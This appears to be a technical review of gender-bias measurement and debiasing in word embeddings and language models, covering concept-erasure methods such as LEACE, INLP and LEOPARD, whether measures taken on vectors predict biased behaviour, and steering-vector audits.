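Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, goes directly to the best direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors exactly when the male and female groups have the same average. The core of the proof is that a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if one replaced every vector with its group's average. If the averages coincide, the classifier has nothing to tell apart. The smallest change that makes them coincide is

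r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with gender, which is a single direction when there are two genders, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the vectors already vary equally in every direction, LEACE removes each vector's component along the line between the two groups' averages.

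The guarantee covers the losses that researchers normally use to train linear classifiers, such as the one in logistic regression, but it does not strictly cover accuracy. Suppose 90% of female words score 1 on some direction and 10% score −9, while male words have the same scores with the signs reversed. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off at zero still sorts 90% of the words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, which would be 0.81 in this example. Real vectors are unlikely to be so lopsided. When *LEACE* applied the method to BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance.

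INLP reaches a similar result but does more damage to the embeddings. On such biographies, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* found that the first round of INLP lowered accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%, and that accuracy took about 100 rounds to fall to chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with deleting the line between the averages once. The single deletion protected about as well as INLP against linear classifiers and changed fewer nearest neighbours, but INLP gave better WEAT scores. Two methods that target the same labels can therefore perform about equally on one test and differ on another.

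### What non-linear classifiers still recover

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to separate, for example if the female words form a ring around the male ones. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to predict gender from vectors after LEACE. The networks were 96.3% accurate on GloVe and 98.6% accurate on BERT's vectors for biographies, compared with 100% and 99.4% before LEACE.

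LEACE barely changed accuracy, but it increased the length of the code for the gender of 100,000 biographies from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, so compression fell from about 37 to 6. Gender had become harder to learn, although a network with enough examples could still learn it.

Earlier non-linear erasure methods protected against little beyond the classifier they trained on. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) erased gender from GloVe using several non-linear kernels. Erasure with a polynomial kernel lowered the accuracy of a classifier using that same kernel to 59% on average, but a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy. A small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure had used. The WEAT effect size still fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 in every case, which would suggest that about half the bias had gone.

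Saillenfest and Lemberger try to make the whole distribution of male vectors match that of female vectors, instead of just the averages. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of dimensions and learns which ones to keep by minimising

(average similarity within male) + (average similarity within female) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

With the similarity measure they use, this quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They get their best results by running LEACE first. The table gives these results for BERT's vectors, for which always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

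| Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender accuracy, small network | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, no erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Bringing gender accuracy close to chance lowered profession accuracy by at least 14 points. Some loss is unavoidable because professions in the biographies correlate with gender, so a method can't remove everything that predicts gender and keep everything about work. The topic objection rests on the same correlation. The loss was smaller in GloVe, where keeping 125 of 300 dimensions brought gender accuracy to 51.8% and lowered the correlation with human ratings of word similarity only from 0.70 to 0.64.

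Even if one small network predicts gender with near-chance accuracy, a stronger one might do better. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a method with a guarantee, but it depends on conditions about the whole population that a sample can't fully confirm.

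### Principal components and WEAT

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026), Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi returned to the older approach of deleting principal components. They computed the components from differences between definitional pairs in GloVe, word2vec and fastText, then deleted them individually and cumulatively. The first component explained about 48% of the variance among the differences, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%.

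Deleting the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and deleting any single later component barely changed it. WEAT scores fell slowly and unevenly as more components were deleted, and sometimes rose. No single component had much effect on them. Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias lies in one direction, while the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions.

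The finding about direct bias is nearly circular, because researchers usually take the first component as the gender direction. Kresin and colleagues do not say how they chose their direction, but any direction close to the first component would give the same result.

The WEAT result is more informative, though "spread over many dimensions" could mislead, because a word's WEAT association also amounts to a projection onto a single direction. That direction depends on the attribute words. If they are names, it may be far from she–he, and deleting the first component removes only the part they share. Deleting a better-chosen direction can lower the effect size much more. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, deleting one principal component lowered the effect size for mathematics and art only from 1.57 to 1.56, while deleting one learned direction lowered it to 0.80.

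Deleting more components also damaged the embeddings. Words kept fewer of their original neighbours, so deleting components beyond the first lost meaning and barely reduced direct bias any further.

### Which tests can grade which method

A test can't grade a debiasing method that sets the test's score directly. Passing it shows only that the software worked.

| Method | Scores it lowers by construction | Tests that can still grade it |
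|---|---|---|
| Deleting a gender direction, GN-GloVe, Sent-debias | Direct bias along that direction | Clustering, neighbours, classification |
| Context-debias | SEAT and direct bias with the same gendered words | Probability scores, a probe tested on stereotyped words |
| INLP, LEACE | Linear classifiers and, in practice, two-group k-means on the same labels | Non-linear classifiers, neighbours |
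| LEOPARD and other non-linear erasure | Classifiers like the one the method targets | Other kinds of classifier, WEAT with new words |
| Counterfactual augmentation | None | All of them |

LEACE affects more tests than the table shows. It gives male- and female-labelled words the same average embedding, so their average projections are equal along every direction. A WEAT that uses those words as its two target sets will therefore also be near zero, whatever attribute words it uses.

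Linear classifiers can still be useful after INLP or LEACE if the researcher trains them on part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a linear classifier may fail to recover gender across a whole dataset but succeed among nurses alone, because gender differences within one group can cancel those within another. For word lists, the researcher would train and test the classifier on sports words only, then on clothing words only. Within a single topic, the classifier can no longer use topic to predict the labels, so a score above chance would also be better evidence that what remains is gender.

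## Whether the tests predict biased behaviour

Even if direct-bias, clustering and classification tests all ranked model A as more biased than model B, this would not show that model A treats women worse. All three tests examine the same vectors, so they could all detect an association that the model never uses when it makes a decision. They could also share a flaw, such as a word list that separates sport from clothing. To find out whether an internal measure predicts unfair treatment, researchers have to compare it with a behavioural measure across many models.

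### Two behavioural measures

In occupation prediction, a system uses a short biography to pick the person's profession from a fixed list. The standard dataset contains almost 400,000 biographies. For each profession, the researcher calculates the share of women in it whom the system classifies correctly, then subtracts the corresponding share for men. The figures below are invented.

| Profession | Share of women | Women identified | Men identified | Gap, in points |
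|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 92% | 84% | +8 |
| Teacher | 60% | 79% | 81% | −2 |
| Surgeon | 15% | 70% | 78% | −8 |

Researchers summarise the gaps in two ways. Adding up their absolute values gives 18 points, which measures the size of the unfairness. Correlating the gaps with the share of women gives 0.97, which shows that the errors follow the stereotype. The correlation does not depend on the size of the gaps, so it would still be 0.97 if every gap were ten times smaller.

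Pronoun resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The usual test for bias in this task, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that each mention two professions. "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" follows the stereotype, and the same sentence with "she" goes against it. A fair system links the pronoun to the physician equally well in both. The measure of bias is the system's F1 score on stereotyped sentences minus its F1 score on the others. F1 combines the share of correct links that the system finds with the share of its links that are correct.

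Behavioural measures can also conflict. Orgad and Belinkov tested an occupation classifier on its original test set and on a version with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. They measured precision, which is the share of people labelled as nurses, for example, who are nurses. The correlation between the gender gap in precision and the share of women was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the balanced one. An internal measure that predicted the first correlation well would predict the second badly.

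### Hundreds of models and no reliable link

Work on debiasing embeddings had long assumed that embeddings with lower internal bias scores lead to fairer systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made them more or less biased in two ways. One was to remove up to 5% of the training text, dropping stereotyped sentences to reduce bias or anti-stereotyped ones to increase it. The other was to adjust a finished embedding, moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. For each version, they computed WEAT and then trained a complete system on the embedding, either to resolve pronouns in English or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. For hate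 speech, they measured biased behaviour as the difference in precision or recall between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women.

No correlation held across all settings. In pronoun resolution, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec and none for fastText. In English hate-speech detection, WEAT scores rose with the gap in recall when the researchers adjusted finished embeddings but fell as the gap widened when they changed the training text, so the pooled results showed no correlation. The Spanish results for gender included no positive correlations.

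The paper's title is slightly too strong, given the result for word2vec. The study covers only static embeddings and one internal measure. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that contextual embeddings are unlikely to do better, because they add complexity. They suspect that fastText behaved erratically because it builds vectors partly from fragments of words, so a change to one word affects others. Current language models also split words into pieces. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments don't test it.

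### Matching the words

The link may be weak because the two kinds of measure covered different stereotypes. One of the WEAT lists compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias compares professions. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) reran the English experiments with word lists taken from the behavioural tests. For WinoBias, they compared its stereotypically male and female professions with "he" and "him" on one side and "she" and "her" on the other. They used 45 versions of each embedding.

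| WEAT word list | Rank correlation with WinoBias bias | Rank correlation with gender gap in hate-speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the behavioural test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made a large difference for pronoun resolution, with both fastText and word2vec, but little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech, so the distance between individual words is a weak predictor of what the system will do.

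However, the experiment changed both the words used to measure bias and the words used to alter the embeddings. When Katô and Miyao measured bias with the WinoBias professions, they also used those professions and similar words to make the embeddings more or less biased. When they measured it with the standard lists, they used those lists to alter the embeddings too. In the first case they were moving "secretary" towards or away from "she", which should change both scores directly. In the second they may have barely moved the professions, which would leave little variation in WinoBias scores to correlate with WEAT. A correlation of 0.9 shows that the two measures respond to the same intervention, but not that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings.

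WEAT scores can correlate strongly with behavioural bias without the two reaching zero at the same point. Among the word2vec embeddings, a WEAT score of zero still corresponded to an F1 gap of around 0.1 on WinoBias. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against substituting WEAT for the behavioural test.

### Debiasing the task instead of the vectors

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov reversed the experiment. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on a task whose training data they had altered to reduce bias, and then checked how its vectors had changed. They used two internal measures, CEAT and compression, the probe score that is higher when a probe can learn gender from fewer examples. They trained ten models on each version of the data.

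For pronoun resolution, they removed names from the training text, added copies with the genders swapped, or did both. For occupation prediction, they tried three changes:

- Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband".
- Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has equal numbers of women and men.
- Oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance.

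The next table shows how much of the variation in each behavioural measure a linear fit on the internal measure explains. "Retrained" refers to a second experiment that kept each model's vectors fixed and trained a new final layer on the original data. Sufficiency measures whether a predicted profession means the same for both genders, for example whether women and men predicted to be teachers are equally likely to be teachers.

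| Behavioural measure | Compression | Compression, retrained | CEAT | CEAT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, F1 gap | 82% | 71% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Occupations, sum of gaps in share identified | 5% | 45% | 2% | 4% |
| Occupations, correlation of those gaps with share of women | 5% | 30% | 4% | 5% |
| Occupations, sufficiency | 20% | 57% | 4% | 3% |

Compression predicted bias in pronoun resolution much better than CEAT did, but the 82% comes mostly from the difference between models trained with gender-swapped text and the other models. The first group had a compression of about 1.5 and an average F1 gap of about 2.4 points, compared with about 2.0 and about 7 points for the second. Two tight groups like these would produce a figure nearly as high as 82% even if compression and behaviour were unrelated within each group.

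The probe also predicted different things in the two tasks. In pronoun resolution, it predicted the stereotyped gender of a profession from the profession's vector, with the pronoun hidden and new professions added during training. This is close to the classification test. In occupation prediction, it predicted the actual gender of the person in the biography, which is often explicit in words like "she". Compression was therefore the better predictor in the task where it measured stereotypes.

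### What a new final layer brings back

In occupation prediction, neither measure explained much of the biased behaviour until Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov retrained the final layer. Breaking the results down by type of training data shows why.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation of gaps with share of women | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
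| Subsampled | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling at first reduced bias far more than the other methods, but most of the bias returned when the final layer was retrained on unbalanced data. Compression had barely fallen, a sign that the vectors still contained gender information. Subsampling had mainly trained the final layer to ignore it. Scrubbing removed more gender information from the vectors, and its smaller improvement survived retraining. The sum of the gaps also rose from 1.60 to 2.16 when the final layer was retrained after subsampling, but stayed at about 2.0 after scrubbing.

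When developers reuse a debiased model for another task, they keep the vectors and train a new final layer, often on data as unbalanced as the original data. Compression then measures how much bias could return, so its poor correlation with the model's present behaviour matters less.

In the most telling experiment, RoBERTa was frozen as released and only a final layer was trained, once on the original data and once on subsampled data. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with the subsampled data, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The two systems have identical vectors, so any test on vectors alone gives them the same score, even though one is much fairer than the other.

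After scrubbing, a probe could still identify the person's gender from the biographies with 68.8% accuracy, down from 90.7% before scrubbing. Some of the clues were words such as "children" and "software", which partly reflect the different professions of women and men. But even among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men.

### How far to trust the result for compression

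An untrained RoBERTa scored 5.6 on compression for the biographies, higher than the 4.1 of the model trained on the original data. Biographies contain so many gendered words that even a model with random weights preserves information about gender. A compression of 4.1 is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything about gender, and only differences between models trained on the same task can be informative.

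The baseline for pronoun resolution was much lower, at 0.83 for an untrained network. RoBERTa scored only 0.96 before training on the task and 1.98 afterwards. Since a useless probe scores about 1, a researcher who tested only the released model would have found no sign of the stereotypes that the probe detected after training. The CEAT score fell with the same training, from 0.49 to 0.35. It is safer to test the model that people will use than the one it started from.

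The comparison between compression and CEAT was also uneven, because the probe used the same biographies or WinoBias sentences as the behavioural measure, while CEAT used its own word lists and sentences from Reddit. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov acknowledge that this may explain part of compression's advantage.

A follow-up by Orgad and Belinkov suggests that whether an internal measure predicts behaviour depends heavily on the text used to compute it. They kept the models trained on biographies but computed compression from WinoBias sentences. Compression then explained only 2.5% of the variation in sufficiency, down from 57%, and did not correlate with the other behavioural measures. The switch probably also changed what the probe had to predict, from a person's gender to a profession's stereotype, so the text may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits with Katô and Miyao's.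 An internal measure has predicted behaviour only when it used the same words or texts as the behavioural test.

The results for a second model, DeBERTa, were weaker. Compression explained at most 8% of the variation in any behavioural measure of occupation prediction before retraining, and at most 25% after.

None of these experiments included direct bias, clustering or the neighbour test. The association tests are similar to direct bias, and their results give little reason to expect direct bias to predict biased behaviour well. But results for WEAT or compression can't establish how strongly clustering correlates with that behaviour.

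### Large language models

Several recent studies report much stronger links between internal scores and behaviour in large language models, but most of this evidence either isn't about gender or uses scores that don't come from vectors.

BiasLens, from Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, does use vectors. To represent a concept such as "doctor", it trains a classifier in each layer to tell sentences about doctors from random web text. It then pushes the model's vectors in the direction the classifiers have learned, until they are 99.9% confident that the text is about doctors. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into a large set of features of which few are active at once, describes the final vector before and after the push. The difference between the two descriptions stands for "doctor". The bias score is

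|cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|

This resembles the association of a single word in WEAT, and like direct bias it discards the sign.

Gao and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.85 with established measures. The comparison with behaviour, however, concerns how well three models judge the sentiment of reviews that mention six topics, such as food and service. The correlation was 0.94 for two Gemma models and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B when they measured behaviour by the difference in F1. Across all four behavioural measures, correlations ranged from −0.94 to 1.00. With only six topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so most of these figures are compatible with chance. (The text and the table also give different correlations for one of the measures.)

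The BiasLens evaluation covers gender only in a comparison with two other scores, using the professions in WinoBias. BiasLens's correlations with SEAT were 0.79, 0.73 and 0.42. SEAT is also an internal measure, so these figures show agreement between two tests on vectors. The other score measures how much more predictable a sentence is to a model with "he" than with "she", which is closer to measuring behaviour. BiasLens's correlations with that score were only 0.49, 0.31 and 0.15.

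*RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) works with probabilities instead of vectors. It gives a model the beginning of a sentence saying that "man" is associated with another word, and records the probability that the next word is "math", "algebra", "poetry" and so on. It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 across the word list, then applies the WEAT formula. In GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, it reproduced all ten associations that psychologists had found in people, including three about gender.

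The evidence that RPAM predicts behaviour concerns word pleasantness and film reviews, not gender. Across 398 words, its pleasantness scores correlated at 0.73 with the ratings Mistral gave when asked. RPAM also matched the models' verdicts on film reviews, with an F1 of 0.74 for Mistral and 0.92 for GPT-2, where guessing would give 0.5. Human ratings predicted Mistral's outputs better than RPAM did, at 0.89 for words and 0.93 for reviews.

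The highest correlations for gender come from Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias, first by letting each model continue the text and then by asking it multiple-choice questions. For each of 40 occupations, they computed how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than "she". These differences correlated at 0.94 or higher between the two methods in every model.

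The study calls the first score intrinsic, but it comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. The second score uses the same formula on the same sentences, so both are behavioural measures as this report uses the term. The study shows that a model's preferences persist when the form of the question changes, but this is not evidence about tests on vectors. The high correlation means that the occupations kept roughly the same order, but it doesn't reflect changes in the size of the bias. On sentences where the grammar settles the answer, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points when it answered multiple-choice questions without examples.

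### Strong associations with little effect on decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested social status instead of gender, using Chilean surnames and eight recent models. It measured association by asking each model to divide 100 points among the kinds of school or university a person with a given surname might have attended. It measured behaviour by having the models score 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the names.

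Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high status than common ones. When the models made decisions about candidates, the difference between elite and common surnames was close to zero for most models. Five of the eight met a preset standard for a negligible effect, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores for candidates with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points.

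Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. This is weak evidence by itself, because with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and hardly any of the models discriminated, which left little discrimination to predict. The stronger evidence is that the same models showed large associations and negligible effects on decisions. Abdullah X did not examine vectors, so the result applies to tests on vectors only by analogy. The candidates also came with clear evidence of merit, and a stereotype might matter more when a model has less information about a candidate.

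### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe shows that a model's vectors contain gender, but the model may still ignore it. The simplest case is a final layer that computes a score from a vector h as

score = w · h + b

Suppose the first number in h records gender perfectly and the second records experience. If w is (0, 2), the score depends only on experience, even though a probe could recover gender from h with 100% accuracy. If w is (1, 2), gender also affects the score. The probe's result is the same in both cases because the probe doesn't use w.

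Changing the vector reveals the difference. Moving h by λ along a direction v changes the score by λ(w · v), which is zero in the first case and nonzero in the second. In a large language model, many further layers process the vector after the change, so a formula this simple can't predict the effect. Instead, a researcher can use a method called steering, which means making the change, running the rest of the model and checking whether the answer changes.

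Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use steering to audit models for bias. They obtain the gender direction from the model's own answers, with the method from their 2025 work. They then take a text about a person, remove explicit signs of gender or make them neutral, and replace the vector h in the chosen layer with

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here v is the gender direction scaled to suit the model, v̂ is the same direction with length 1, and ρ is how far h lies from the neutral point along v̂. The first step makes h neutral, and the second moves it towards one gender. The coefficient λ runs from −1 to 1, a range meant to match how strongly gendered the model's answers can be for real text.

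Suppose a loan applicant's vector is (0.3, 0.8), the neutral point is at zero and v is (0.5, 0). Neutralising the vector gives (0, 0.8), and steering it both ways gives (0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.8). If the model calls the applicant a good risk with a probability of 0.58 for one steered vector and 0.71 for the other, its decision depends on the gender direction. If the probability stays the same, the original vector contained gender information but the decision did not depend on it, at least not from that layer and along that direction.

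Cyberey and colleagues tested steering on simulated court judgments, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They compared it with the usual audit, which changes words in the input that indicate a protected group such as women. Steering often indicated that predictions depended substantially on such attributes even where the usual audit found little or no bias. One explanation is that models also infer gender from indirect clues, as the probe did from scrubbed biographies, and swapping "he" for "she" leaves those clues in place. In support of this explanation, Cyberey and colleagues report that a different way of changing the input text also revealed bias that the usual audit had missed.

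The method depends on the gender direction representing gender rather than things associated with it, such as occupation. Cyberey and colleagues deliberately learn the direction from text that includes stereotyped traits and occupations as well as pronouns. Moving an applicant's vector along it might therefore make the model treat the applicant more like a nurse than an engineer, and a credit decision could change because of the implied income. This is less of a concern because they found that steering had little effect on other relevant variables. A further check would be to steer by the same distance along an unrelated direction, such as "river" minus "office". If the model reacted just as strongly, it would be sensitive to any disturbance, not specifically to gender.

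Steering can also produce vectors that no real applicant's text would produce. A model's output might change with such a vector even if it is the same for actual women and men, so a large effect is best treated as a reason to look for real inputs that produce the same difference.
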